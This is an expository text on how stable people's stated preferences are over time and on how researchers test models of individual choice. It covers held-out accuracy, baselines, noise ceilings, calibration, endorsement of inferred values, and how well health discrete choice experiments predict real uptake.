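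Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed studies that asked people more than once about end-of-life care. Of the 24 studies with usable figures, 17 found that more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among people in hospital and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness. Preferences to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it. Nine of the studies looked at changes in health and found no consistent effect. The intervals and the definitions of stability varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one estimate.

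A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found less stability across 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. The first two assessments were from moments to six months apart, and some studies followed patients for up to six years. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point.

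The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes her answer even once, so a patient who is assessed more often is more likely to be counted. Suppose a patient gives her usual answer 90 percent of the time and never changes her underlying view. The chance of seeing at least one change is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 18 percent, if a researcher asks her twice, and 52 percent if the researcher asks seven times.

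Among the 15 best studies, Murali and colleagues found that each additional assessment was associated with about seven more patients in every hundred changing their preferences. In the example, the rise from 18 to 52 percent also averages about seven points per assessment. The match is partly coincidence, since 90 percent is an arbitrary choice and the studies differ in many other ways. Still, it means the pattern alone can't show that patients' underlying views are changing.

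Studies that link changed answers to events give better evidence that preferences really changed. In one, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards quality of life over length of life. In a third, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change towards aggressive treatment. One study linked poor general well-being to more change, but another linked it to less.

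The evidence is mixed on whether advance care planning makes people's preferences more stable. Auriemma and colleagues found greater stability among people who had engaged in it, but this may be because people with settled views are more willing to plan. Murali and colleagues found one study in which patients with an existing plan were more likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die, and another that found no link. In three randomized trials, planning between assessments had no significant effect on whether preferences changed, and a fourth trial found no difference between two forms of planning.

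How consistent people are depends on the question. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, 86 percent of participants kept the same treatment preferences for six imagined illnesses over 18 months. Additional illness or the death of a relative made a change more likely, but a hospital stay didn't. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, 86 percent of frail older people were consistent over 24 weeks about how important it was to be comfortable, but only 61 percent were consistent about how important it was to extend life, which is the preference a doctor most needs to know before starting or withholding life support.

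Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and their co-authors asked older adults in repeated interviews whether severe states of health were better or worse than death. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports that between a quarter and a third of those who first rated a coma, chronic uncontrolled pain or the inability to reason or communicate as worse than death later rated it as better. Changes were more common when the interval between interviews was longer. A directive written after the first interview could therefore have led to less treatment than the person would have wanted by the second.

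### Noise, learning or a new value?

Suppose a respondent counts heavy drinking against kidney patients in her first session but ignores it by her fourth. She might have grown tired and stopped reading that row. She might have realised that she only cared whether the patient would look after the new kidney, and that drinking before diagnosis is a poor predictor of that. Or she might have decided, after a friend told her about his alcoholism, that it is wrong to hold an illness against anyone. Her 240 choices could be exactly the same in all three cases.

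| Why her answers changed | What her choices look like | What a model should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Slips or passing moods | Back and forth around one centre | An average of her answers |
| No settled view | Back and forth | Neither answer |
| Tiredness | A lasting shift, often to fewer attributes | The earlier answers |
| She worked out what she already valued | A lasting shift, often to fewer attributes | The later answers |
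| She adopted a new value | A lasting shift | Usually the later answers |

With enough sessions, a researcher can tell from people's choices whether their answers go back and forth or shift and stay there. But when several explanations fit the same pattern, the choices don't show which one is right, and those explanations call for different responses. Keswani and colleagues run into this problem with the participants who relied on fewer attributes over time, who may have been tired or may have learned what matters to them. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices alone.

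Developers have to decide why people's answers change before choosing between existing technical fixes for inconsistency. One method gives recent answers more weight, which is right for someone who has learned something but wrong for someone who is getting tired. Another treats inconsistent answers as errors and tries to limit their influence, which suits slips but would discard the first signs of a real change of mind.

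Boerstler and colleagues add that a respondent might be indifferent between two patients and choose a different one each time, even though her values are stable. If a hospital's model treated her latest choice as a firm preference, a patient would miss out on a kidney because of a preference the respondent doesn't have.

### Which answer should count

The usual argument for the later answer is that the person has had more time to think, and that people are entitled to change their minds. A patient who refused a ventilator when she was healthy may accept one after months of illness because she finds being ill more bearable than she had imagined. Holding her to the earlier refusal would give her guess about illness more weight than her experience of it.

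But a later answer isn't always better informed. If she now wants every available treatment because she wrongly believes treatment will cure her, her values may be the same as before. If she refuses treatment during a depression that is likely to lift, many people would hesitate to take that refusal as her considered view. Some people write a directive because they expect to be frightened later and don't want to make the decision out of fear, so following their latest answer would defeat the directive's purpose.

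So we should judge a changed answer by whether the person would stand by the change, knowing the facts and aware of both answers, rather than by its date. If we can't find out, a model should at least report that her answers conflict, and it has little basis for a confident prediction on a close case. Similarly, Murali and colleagues want medical care planning to become a continuing process that prepares patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on preferences recorded in advance. That works well while a patient can still take part, but once she has lost the capacity to decide, her last stated preference may be months old, and she can't say whether she would still endorse it.

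Before that point, someone can ask the respondent who stopped counting drinking why her answer changed. She could say in one sentence whether she had been tired or had changed her view of alcoholism. Keswani and colleagues asked for reasons only at the end of the fifth session, when participants described their strategies and ranked the attributes. That can reveal how someone says she decides, but not why she chose A on Monday and B on Thursday. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review, found only four studies of people's general goals of care. Three of them asked participants to rate a list of preferences and then explored why the ratings had changed or stayed the same.

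Showing people the contradiction probably helps. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues almost never took back a choice when a window asked them to confirm it, but the window didn't mention that they had chosen the other patient before. A researcher could put the two answers side by side and ask which one the person stands by. The risk is that the person picks one just to seem consistent and then invents a reason for it. A researcher who asks for the reason as well as the choice can check that reason. If a patient says she wants aggressive treatment because it will cure her, a doctor can explain that it won't and ask her again.

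## How is a learned prediction tested against what the person says?

Asking people to explain a changed answer can show what they value, but a researcher who has fitted a model to their choices also needs to check whether the model is right about them. The researcher can test whether it predicts answers that weren't used to fit it, or describe the inferred values to each person and ask whether they agree.

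A flexible enough model can reproduce every answer it learned from, so a good fit to those answers is little evidence that it can predict new ones. Researchers keep some answers back, fit the model to the rest and count how many of the *held-out choices* it predicts correctly, as Keswani and colleagues did in the repeated kidney survey. When there are few answers, researchers can hold back one at a time. With 20 choices, they fit the model to 19, predict the remaining one, and repeat until each choice has been held back once.

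### How the test can flatter a model

A model can score well because the questions are easy. Suppose 60 of 100 held-out pairs are so lopsided that nearly everyone picks the same patient. A model that gets 59 of these right and 28 of the other 40 scores 87 percent overall, but only 70 percent on the pairs that divide people. A researcher can show this difference by reporting accuracy on the divisive pairs separately.

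The test questions may also resemble the ones used for fitting. In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, the six repeated pairs made up a fifth of the questions. If a researcher splits answers like these at random, copies of the same pair will end up in both the fitting set and the test set, and a model can predict the test answers by memorizing the person's earlier ones. Keeping all copies of a pair in the same set prevents this. A tougher test would use different kinds of patients, for example fitting the model to pairs with up to two dependents and testing it on pairs with four. A model that gives every dependent the same weight might pass the ordinary test but fail this one.

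Finally, answers from the same person may appear in both the training and test data. Keswani and colleagues trained GPT-2 on half of every participant's answers and tested it on the other half, which shows how well it predicts new answers from people it has learned from. To test how well it predicts a stranger's answers, a researcher has to keep all of some participants' answers out of training. Even with a model of one person, a random split puts answers from the same day in both sets, so if she misread a row on Tuesday, the mistake affects both training and testing. Training on one session and testing on later ones, as Keswani and colleagues also did, is closer to how people would use the model.

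### What a score has to beat

If 80 percent of people refuse a treatment, a model that always predicts refusal is right 80 percent of the time without using any information about the individual. An accuracy of 80 percent is therefore impressive only if simpler predictions do worse.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of systems that imitate individual evaluators, used several such baselines. Its evaluators could prefer A, prefer B or stay neutral, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The other baselines were the most common answer overall, each evaluator's own most common answer, and the majority answer among the three people who had judged the same item, which is hard to beat because it uses answers the model never sees.

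Each baseline rules out a different way of doing well without understanding the person. Suppose a patient would accept seven of ten treatments. Always predicting refusal would be right about three. Always predicting acceptance would be right about seven without identifying which three she would refuse, so a useful model of her has to be more than 70 percent accurate.

When a kidney survey randomizes which patient is labeled A, a model that always predicts patient A is right about half the time, and almost any model looks good by comparison. A better baseline is to predict the majority's choice for each pair. In the survey by Dickerson and colleagues, that baseline would have scored about 83 percent.

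### How high a score can go

If a respondent sometimes changes her answer, there is a limit to how well anyone can predict it. Suppose she picks her usual patient with probability p, where p is at least one half, and each answer is independent of the others. If a model predicts her usual patient a share q of the time and the other patient the rest of the time, its expected accuracy is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

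This is highest when q is 1, which gives an accuracy of p. No predictor can be expected to do better.

Researchers often compare models with a different number, which is how often people agree with themselves when asked twice. Two answers from the same respondent match if she picks her usual patient both times or the other patient both times, so the probability of a match is

p² + (1 − p)².

| Probability of her usual answer | Best expected accuracy | Two of her answers agree |
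|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

Repeat agreement is lower because it uses one unreliable answer to predict another. When p is 0.9, her first answer is the unusual one a tenth of the time. A model fitted to many of her answers can average out these lapses and predict her usual choice every time. If the model scores 86 percent, someone who divides that by the repeat agreement of 82 percent will report that the model predicts her better than she predicts herself, although it is four points below the ceiling of 90 percent.

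Researchers studying *digital twins*, language models that use a person's earlier answers to predict new ones, commonly divide a twin's accuracy by people's raw agreement with their own earlier answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the average agreement between people's first and repeated answers to 88 held-out questions was 81.7 percent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins' accuracy was 71.7 percent, or about 87.7 percent of that human benchmark.

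For questions with two options, the formula can be reversed. If two answers agree with probability a, then

p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2.

If everyone wavers equally on every question, an agreement of 81.7 percent gives a ceiling of about 90 percent, and the twins would have reached only 80 percent of it. If some answers are firm and others are nearly random, the ceiling is lower, though never below 81.7 percent. The exact figure would need a different calculation, because some answers were numbers, which the researchers scored by how close they were.

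Other fields have the same problem. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that agreement between two human markers understates how well a program could match the average of their marks, and that the gap widens as the markers become less reliable. A prediction's correlation with human ratings can be no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a reliability of 0.81 would allow a correlation of up to 0.90. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this rule for ratings of how authentic images look.

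The ceiling depends on what information the predictor has. If a respondent tends to pick the patient on the left when she is tired, someone who knows that she is tired and which patient is on the left could predict her choices with accuracy above p. Repeat agreement can also be misleadingly high if she remembers her first answer and sticks to it. And a model can score above the ceiling by luck in a short test. With p at 0.9, a model that always predicts her usual choice has a 12 percent chance of getting 20 out of 20.

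A researcher can raise the ceiling by asking each test question three times and using the majority answer. If p is 0.9, that majority matches her usual choice 97 percent of the time, which makes it easier to tell a model's mistakes from hers.

A score is easier to judge when the baseline and the ceiling are known. If the baseline is 80 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, a model that scores 84 percent has made 40 percent of the possible improvement.

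### Does 90 percent mean 90 percent?

Accuracy counts a prediction made with 51 percent confidence the same as one made with 99 percent. *Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match how often people make the predicted choices. When a calibrated model gives patient A a 70 percent chance of being chosen, people choose A about 70 percent of the time. If a model gives A a 90 percent chance in each of 100 pairs and respondents choose A in only 75, its accuracy is 75 percent, but it is overconfident because its probabilities implied about ten mistakes and it made 25.

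Doubling every weight in a logit model pushes its probabilities towards zero or 100 percent without changing its predicted choices, so a calibration test can detect this error but an accuracy test can't.

Errors in a model's confidence matter when people use that confidence to decide whether to rely on the model. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a digital twin that answers survey questions for an online worker. It answers alone if its confidence is above 75 percent and otherwise passes the question to the worker. In a test, it answered about 51 percent of the questions alone. If it had been right only 60 percent of the time when it was 80 percent confident, it would have answered many questions that it should have passed to the worker. A hospital would face the same risk if it let software decide clear cases and sent close ones to a committee.

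But calibration doesn't show that a model can tell people apart. If 80 percent of patients refuse a treatment, a model that gives every patient an 80 percent chance of refusing is perfectly calibrated.

A model can also match a population's percentages while misjudging its members. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse, and a model predicts that exactly 80 will refuse but picks them at random. On average, it will correctly predict 64 refusals and four acceptances, for an accuracy of 68 percent. Predicting that everyone refuses would be 80 percent accurate, even though it gets the population's percentages wrong.

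In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the average score on a questionnaire scale was 3.579 for people and 3.573 for their digital twins. But the twins' scores varied less from one person to the next, which the averages alone don't show.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore measures two correlations as well as accuracy. One compares different people's answers to the same question, and the other compares one person's answers across many questions. The second can be high even if the model has no information about the person. Most people probably care more about years of life than about hours of work, so a model that gave everyone the average weights would reproduce much of each person's pattern without identifying who cares unusually strongly about work.

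### Asking people whether the description is right

Prediction tests can't distinguish between two accounts of a person's values that predict the same choices. *Endorsement* adds a different kind of evidence. The researcher shows people what a model has inferred about them and asks whether they agree.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used both kinds of test in two experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people made 20 choices between actions in everyday moral dilemmas, picking the one that seemed more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people made 20 choices between films they might watch.

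The options were pieces of text, so there was no ready-made list of attributes. Software converted each text into 4,096 numbers, far too many to weight separately using 20 choices. The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing either option in 100 pairs and condense them into a short list of qualities. They used ten qualities per experiment, including moral integrity, privacy and respect for tradition for dilemmas, and humour and action for films. The language model then judged which options had more of each quality, and the researchers used its judgments to work out how each quality related to the 4,096 numbers. Each person's model then needed only ten weights. It predicted held-out choices better than a model built on ten random combinations of the numbers, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

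Two of the three randomly assigned groups could also correct what the program inferred from each choice. The program found the three qualities on which the two options differed most, relative to the usual range for each quality, and turned each difference into a sentence. If someone picked an action with much more integrity than the alternative, the sentence was "You prioritize moral integrity." For smaller or opposite differences, "prioritize" became "value", "are neutral about", "underweight" or "downplay". For films, the scale ran from "love" to "prefer to skip".

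One group could keep or remove each sentence, and the other could change it to any of the five levels. The program averaged the corrected levels for each quality, counting a removed sentence as zero, and pulled the person's fitted weights towards these averages. For instance, if someone removed six of eight sentences suggesting that she prioritizes privacy, her average for privacy would fall to a quarter of what it would have been. Her fitted weight for privacy would then fall relative to her other weights unless her choices strongly supported it.

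At the end, participants saw two descriptions of their preferences, one from the model that used their corrections and one from a model fitted only to their choices. They said which they preferred on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the description that used their corrections.

| | Gain in accuracy, tuned settings | Gain in accuracy, live settings | Preference for corrected description |
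|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 points | +1.1 points (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.37 |

The settings include how strongly the corrections affect the weights. For the main analysis, the researchers tuned the settings on some participants and measured the gain on others. The descriptions people judged came from models with the fixed settings used during the experiment, so the middle column is the fairer comparison with the last one. On films, neither kind of correction detectably improved those models' predictions, yet people preferred the corrected descriptions by a wider margin than on dilemmas.

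The 4.5-point gain may also overstate how much the corrections help, because it came mostly from settings that did little to keep weights small. With so little restraint, a model fitted to 20 choices alone can fit chance patterns instead of preferences, so the corrections may have looked more helpful partly because they were compared with a worse model. When the researchers fixed the restraint at a stronger level, the best gain they found for the same group was 2.5 points, even though they tuned the other settings on the same people they scored.

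Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to put their taste in films into words. Alternatively, participants may have recognized their own edits. Someone who has just changed "action" to "love" several times will probably like a description that puts action near the top, whether or not it predicts what she will watch. The corrections may also have contained information that the test couldn't detect. If few of the 20 pairs involved historical films, knowing that a participant loves them would barely improve the predictions.

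Participants also rated one prediction from each model, usually on a pair where the models disagreed. They rated the corrected model's predictions higher in both experiments, which suggests that the corrections did more than make the summary sound familiar. But one prediction per model is a small sample of each person's preferences. The learning curves show that corrections improved accuracy most after only a few choices, and that the advantage shrank as the number of choices grew.

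Endorsement also needs a baseline, because almost anyone would agree that they value moral integrity, and so their agreement shows little. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making people choose between two descriptions. A researcher could also include a description of a stranger, or repeat the comparison weeks later, when participants have forgotten their edits.

### What people say matters to them

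Another way to check a model is to ask people directly how important each attribute is. After the fifth session of the kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rate how much each of the eight attributes had influenced them, on a scale from −3 (strongly against a patient) to 3 (strongly in favour). The researchers compared participants' ratings, rankings and written strategies with the importance of each attribute in the models fitted to their choices.

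The ratings differed most from the fitted importance among people who gave the most stable answers. Their choices depended on only a few attributes, but they rated many more as relevant. People with less stable answers used many attributes and rated many as relevant.

The rating scale may explain part of this. Suppose 80 percent of the fitted importance for one respondent comes from years of life and the rest from dependents. She rates years of life 3, dependents 2, drinking 1 and waiting time 1, so years of life gets only 43 percent of her total. To show that it mattered four times as much as dependents, she would have had to rate dependents below 1. Rankings avoid this problem, and the groups didn't differ significantly when the researchers compared rankings or written strategies. The difference in ratings was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

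People may also mean something else by "important". A respondent who always checks the waiting list but uses it only to break ties can truthfully say that she considers it every time, even though it will get a small weight because it rarely changes her choice.

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's ratings of their own values can predict their choices. Forty people rated the importance of six values, including curiosity, security and fairness, and then ranked possible actions in 11 scenarios set in the home. The model picked a person's first choice 46 percent of the time with that person's ratings and 32 percent of the time without them. This comparison is a good way to measure what the ratings add, although always predicting the group's favourite action might have beaten 32 percent. The bigger problem is that the instructions told participants to be guided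 by their stated values when ranking the actions. The study therefore shows that people can follow value ratings they have just given, which is easier than describing the values that normally guide them.

### When someone rejects an accurate description

Suppose a model correctly predicts 90 percent of a respondent's choices about which patient should get a kidney, which is as well as anyone could do, and describes her as holding heavy drinking against patients. She says the description is wrong.

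She may be right. Perhaps, like some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, she counts drinking only as a sign of how a patient will treat the new kidney. The held-out test couldn't show this, because every question gave the patients' drinking before diagnosis and none mentioned recovery. The researcher can test her explanation by showing her a pair of patients in which the heavier drinker has been sober for ten years. If she stops counting his drinking against him, her explanation was better than the model's.

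If she still marks him down, the description may be accurate but unwelcome. She may not have noticed the pattern, may not want to admit it to a researcher, or may recognize it and disown it. Showing her the relevant choices and asking whether she would change any of them helps separate these cases. If she would, the model correctly describes what she did but not what she thinks she should do. She may also object only to the wording. "You downplay social harmony" sounds like an accusation, but she might accept "You give social harmony less weight than most people do."

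If a person examines and rejects the weight a model gives to drinking, whether to keep that weight depends on the model's purpose. A researcher who only wants to forecast her next survey answers can keep it as long as it predicts them. A hospital that wants to act on her values has much less reason to use it, because its accuracy shows only that she often chooses that way.

But her rejection shouldn't automatically settle the matter. Suppose she insists that hours of work make no difference to her, then picks the patient who can work more in all five pairs that differ in nothing else. If she were choosing at random, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time. She may be mistaken about herself, or she may think the difference is trivial and have used it only because the survey made her choose. Adding a coin flip as an option would help distinguish these explanations.

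All of these checks require a person who can answer. A patient who has lost the capacity to decide can't object to a description of her values, so anyone who plans to rely on a model of her choices has to show her that description while she still has capacity and record what she disputes.

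## Do people do what they said they would do?

A respondent can answer every question consistently, agree with the model's description of her values and still act differently when the choice is real. It is easier for her to say in a survey that she would accept a vaccine than to find time to visit a clinic, have the injection and perhaps feel ill the next day.

*Hypothetical bias* is a systematic difference between choices in imagined situations and choices with real consequences. If ten people say yes and then refuse, and ten others do the opposite, a survey is wrong about twenty people but its total is still right. The total is wrong when most of the people who switch do so in the same direction.

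*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) points out that no theory of hypothetical bias is widely accepted. The bias may arise because a scenario leaves out part of the real choice, or because respondents haven't decided what they want. Some people also have a reason to exaggerate. For instance, someone who would like a screening service near her home loses nothing by saying she would use it.

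### Takers and refusers

To measure the gap between stated and actual choices, health researchers run a discrete choice experiment about something people will soon be able to accept or refuse, such as a vaccine. They fit a model to the responses, use it to predict what each respondent will do, and then check the respondents' medical records. Two measures from the evaluation of medical tests describe how accurate the predictions were. *Sensitivity* is the share of predictions that were correct among people who accepted the option, and *specificity* is the same share among people who declined it.

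Sensitivity and specificity have to be read together, because a model that predicts "yes" for everybody has a sensitivity of 100 percent but a specificity of zero.

Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, searched six databases up to July 2024 and found only 14 studies that compared predicted health choices with real ones. Ten of them had enough data on individuals to be pooled. In the pooled estimates, the models correctly identified 89 percent of the people who took up an option (sensitivity, 95 percent confidence interval 77 to 95), but only 52 percent of those who didn't (specificity, 32 to 72).

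Suppose a clinic offers a vaccine to 1,000 people and 500 accept. A model with these pooled figures would do as follows.

| | Model predicts yes | Model predicts no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the vaccine | 445 | 55 | 500 |
| Refuses the vaccine | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| Total | 685 | 315 | 1,000 |

The model predicts 68.5 percent uptake when actual uptake is 50 percent. A clinic with 1,000 patients that ordered vaccine based on this prediction would have 185 doses left over.

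The size of the error depends on how many people really accept. If u is the true uptake,

predicted uptake = 0.89 × u + 0.48 × (1 − u) = 0.48 + 0.41 × u.

The model predicts that 52 percent will accept when only 10 percent do, and 85 percent when 90 percent do. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 81 percent accept.

The specificity is too uncertain for researchers to correct a forecast by solving this formula for true uptake. If the model predicts 68.5 percent uptake and its sensitivity is 89 percent, the true uptake would be 2 percent with a specificity of 32 percent, and 66 percent with a specificity of 72 percent. Both specificities lie within the confidence interval.

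In the table, each person is either a yes or a no, but a researcher who needs only the total can add up probabilities instead. If 100 people each have a 60 percent chance of accepting, adding the probabilities gives 60 acceptances, while sorting people into yes and no gives 100. A model can therefore forecast demand better than its specificity suggests.

### Has prediction improved?

The 2018 review by Quaife and colleagues could pool only six studies. It found a sensitivity of 88 percent, almost the same as in the newer review, but a specificity of just 34 percent. Of 844 predictions, 75 percent were correct, and about two-thirds of the wrong ones were predictions that someone would take up the option when they didn't.

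Each review also fitted a single summary curve to all its studies and reported the area under it. Adjusting a model to predict yes more often raises its sensitivity but lowers its specificity, and the curve shows this trade-off. An area of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 means prediction no better than guessing. The area was 0.60 in the 2018 review and 0.81 in the 2025 review.

Much of this apparently large improvement comes from three of the ten studies pooled in 2025, all by Esther de Bekker-Grob and her colleagues in the Netherlands. De Bekker-Grob also co-wrote the review. When Zhang and colleagues left those three studies out, sensitivity fell to 85 percent and specificity to 39 percent, not far above the earlier figure.

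The studies also differ so much that no average describes them well. I², the share of the variation between results beyond what chance would produce, was 97 percent for sensitivity and 95 percent for specificity. The counts that Zhang and colleagues collected for six of the comparisons show the range.

| What the model predicted | People compared | Real uptake | Predicted uptake | Sensitivity | Specificity |
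|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands (2019) | 418 | 63% | 61% | 94% | 94% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands (2019) | 406 | 92% | 93% | 99% | 76% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands (2022) | 568 | 92% | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Infant hepatitis B vaccination, Netherlands (2015) | 247 | 84% | 91% | 92% | 15% |
| Heart screening at a pharmacy, Scotland (2016) | 133 | 29% | 82% | 92% | 22% |
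| Talk about drinking at a pharmacy, Thailand (2022) | 162 | 27% | 33% | 28% | 65% |

The Scottish study is a clear case of hypothetical bias, because the model predicted nearly three times as many takers as there were. In the Thai study, the model predicted the total almost correctly but was wrong about which people would take part. Of those it predicted would take part, 22 percent did, compared with 29 percent of those it predicted would decline.

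The flu study is the most impressive because its model was right 94 percent of the time, while predicting that everyone would have the vaccine would have been right 63 percent of the time. For bowel cancer screening, predicting that everyone would be screened would have been right 92 percent of the time, which leaves a model much less room to improve. But flu vaccination is annual, so some respondents in the flu study may have answered the survey by recalling what they usually do.

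### Parents and the hepatitis B vaccine

In the infant vaccination study, *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (2015), Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues wrote to the parents of 2,000 newborns shortly before the Netherlands began offering every baby the hepatitis B vaccine. Parents saw four pairs of situations, which differed in features such as what was known about side effects, whether friends were vaccinating their children and who was spreading a story about a child taken to hospital after the injection. From each pair, parents chose the situation in which they would be more inclined to vaccinate, then rated how certain they were that they would. The researchers treated a rating below 6 out of 10 as a refusal.

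About four weeks later, parents who had agreed to a follow-up study received a letter offering them the vaccine. The researchers then looked up whether the parents had accepted it. The model's predictions were right for 80 percent of the 247 parents compared, but 84 percent had accepted the vaccine, so predicting acceptance for everyone would have been more accurate. The model predicted that 23 parents would refuse, and 17 of them accepted. It also wrongly predicted acceptance for 33 of the 39 parents who refused.

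Lambooij and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance in the same way as the model stability measure in the repeated kidney survey. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.09 and not statistically significant, so the experiment gave the researchers almost no information about which parents would refuse.

It did somewhat better at forecasting the total. Averaging the probabilities over the whole range of estimated preferences gave an expected uptake of 76 percent, with a confidence interval from 44 to 94 percent. The true uptake was 84 percent, slightly closer to the 91 percent obtained by counting parents one by one.

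Fewer than half of the 2,000 families returned the questionnaire, and the 247 parents in the comparison had also agreed to take part in a second study. Parents who cooperate with researchers twice may be more willing than most to accept what a health service offers. Quaife and colleagues warn that if people who accept an offer are more likely to stay in a study than people who refuse it, the study will overstate how well the method predicts behaviour.

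### Why refusers are hard to identify

In a test like this, everyone faces the same real vaccine. A model with one set of weights gives that vaccine the same utility for everyone, so it must make the same prediction for everyone. If 65 percent of people prefer the vaccine to no vaccine, the model will predict that everyone will accept it, and will be wrong about each person who refuses. To predict who will refuse, a researcher has to model differences between people.

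De Bekker-Grob's 2019 study of flu vaccination and screening used a model in which the weights could vary with people's characteristics, the size of the random errors could vary, and each person could have their own general inclination to refuse. That inclination matters because some people will decline a vaccine however safe and effective it is in the survey. Zhang and colleagues found higher specificity in studies that used this kind of model.

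All of those studies came from the same team, so something else about the team's work may explain the result. The table above allows a rough comparison of the 2019 and 2022 screening studies. Both allowed weights to vary with people's characteristics, but only the 2019 study also let the inclination to refuse differ between people. Its specificity was 76 percent, compared with 6 percent in the 2022 study. However, the two studies surveyed different people and had only 33 and 48 refusers to identify.

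Sensitivity was higher for decisions about prevention, such as vaccination and screening, than for decisions about treatment, perhaps because deciding whether to have one injection is simpler than deciding how to manage an illness. Specificity was higher when the survey took place in a clinical setting, where the choice may feel more real. In one such study, people answered questions about chlamydia screening shortly before a doctor offered them the test. Zhang and colleagues note that the survey may have helped those people make up their minds, which would mean that it partly caused the behaviour it was used to predict.

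### The untested trade-offs

A correct prediction of uptake is weak evidence that a model's weights are right. Suppose one model assigns a vaccine a utility of +3 for its protection and −1 for its side effects, while another assigns +6 and −4. The total is +2 in both, so they predict the same uptake. Their predictions would differ for a vaccine with two-thirds of the protection and half the side effects, which has a utility of +1.5 in the first model and +2 in the second.

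None of the 14 studies tested whether the trade-offs between attributes carry over to real life. Such a test needs real options whose attributes vary. For example, if a health service offered different groups different versions of a vaccine or an appointment, a researcher could fit weights to what people did and compare them with the weights from the survey.

The evidence that stated choices predict behaviour comes almost entirely from simple questions about whether people will say yes. This is a serious gap for the uses of choice models described so far, which require knowing how people make trade-offs. A regulator may want to know how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit, and a hospital may want to know how many years of life should offset a longer wait.

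### A kidney for a real cat

Researchers can't allocate human kidneys to check survey answers, so the economist Colin Sullivan studied kidney transplants in cats. Cats often die of kidney failure, and three American veterinary centres offer transplants. The donors are shelter cats, which the patient's owner then adopts, so transplants are limited by money rather than by a shortage of organs. For the working paper *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death* (2020), Sullivan offered $12,000 towards one operation and let survey participants decide which of two cats would receive it.

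The 311 participants, all online workers in the United States, first answered hypothetical questions about cats and about people. They then signed a second consent form explaining that their remaining answers might decide a real transplant, and answered the same questions again. Sullivan would pick one participant at random and give the money to the cat that best matched that person's choices.

In one question, cat A would live for 6 months without the transplant and 24 with it. Cat B would live for 9 months without it, and its survival with the transplant increased row by row from 24 to 48 months. The participant marked the row at which she would switch from A to B. Someone who cares only about the total months lived by both cats switches once B would live more than 27 months with the transplant, because 6 + 27 equals 24 + 9. Someone who also cares about equality switches at a later row,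 because choosing B leaves A with only 6 months.

Sullivan summarised each person's answers with a number, ρ, from the formula

u = (a^ρ + b^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a and b are the months that the two cats live. When ρ is 1, only the total counts. As ρ falls, the shorter life counts for more. Near zero, the participant switches at 36 months, and at −1 she never switches, however long B would live. Sullivan called people with a positive ρ efficiency-seeking and people with a negative ρ equality-seeking.

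Participants also ranked five rules for choosing a patient: adding the most months of life, choosing whoever would live longest with the organ, choosing whoever would die first without it, picking at random, or performing no transplant.

| Change between the hypothetical and the real round | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Ranked the five rules differently | 46% |
| Changed their favourite rule | 25% |
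| Changed at least one of the four choices between patients | 83% |
| Moved between efficiency-seeking and equality-seeking | 26% |

The group as a whole hardly changed. About as many people moved towards equality as towards efficiency. The average ρ was −0.32 in the hypothetical round and −0.29 in the real one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall ranking of the rules stayed the same.

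Sullivan concludes that hypothetical answers may be reliable in the aggregate but noisy for individuals. Among 100 people, 13 might switch from equality to efficiency when the choice became real, and 13 might switch the other way. A policy based on the group's hypothetical answers would be the same as one based on its real answers, but predicting each person's real choice from their hypothetical answers would give the wrong result for 26 people.

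### What the cats can't settle

The changes may have had little to do with the stakes. Participants never answered the hypothetical questions twice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers anyway. Participants in the repeated kidney surveys changed their answers within days, even though nothing was at stake. Some of the figures also count changes as small as moving a switching point by a single month. If people have a 64 percent chance of repeating each of four answers exactly, 83 percent of them will change at least one.

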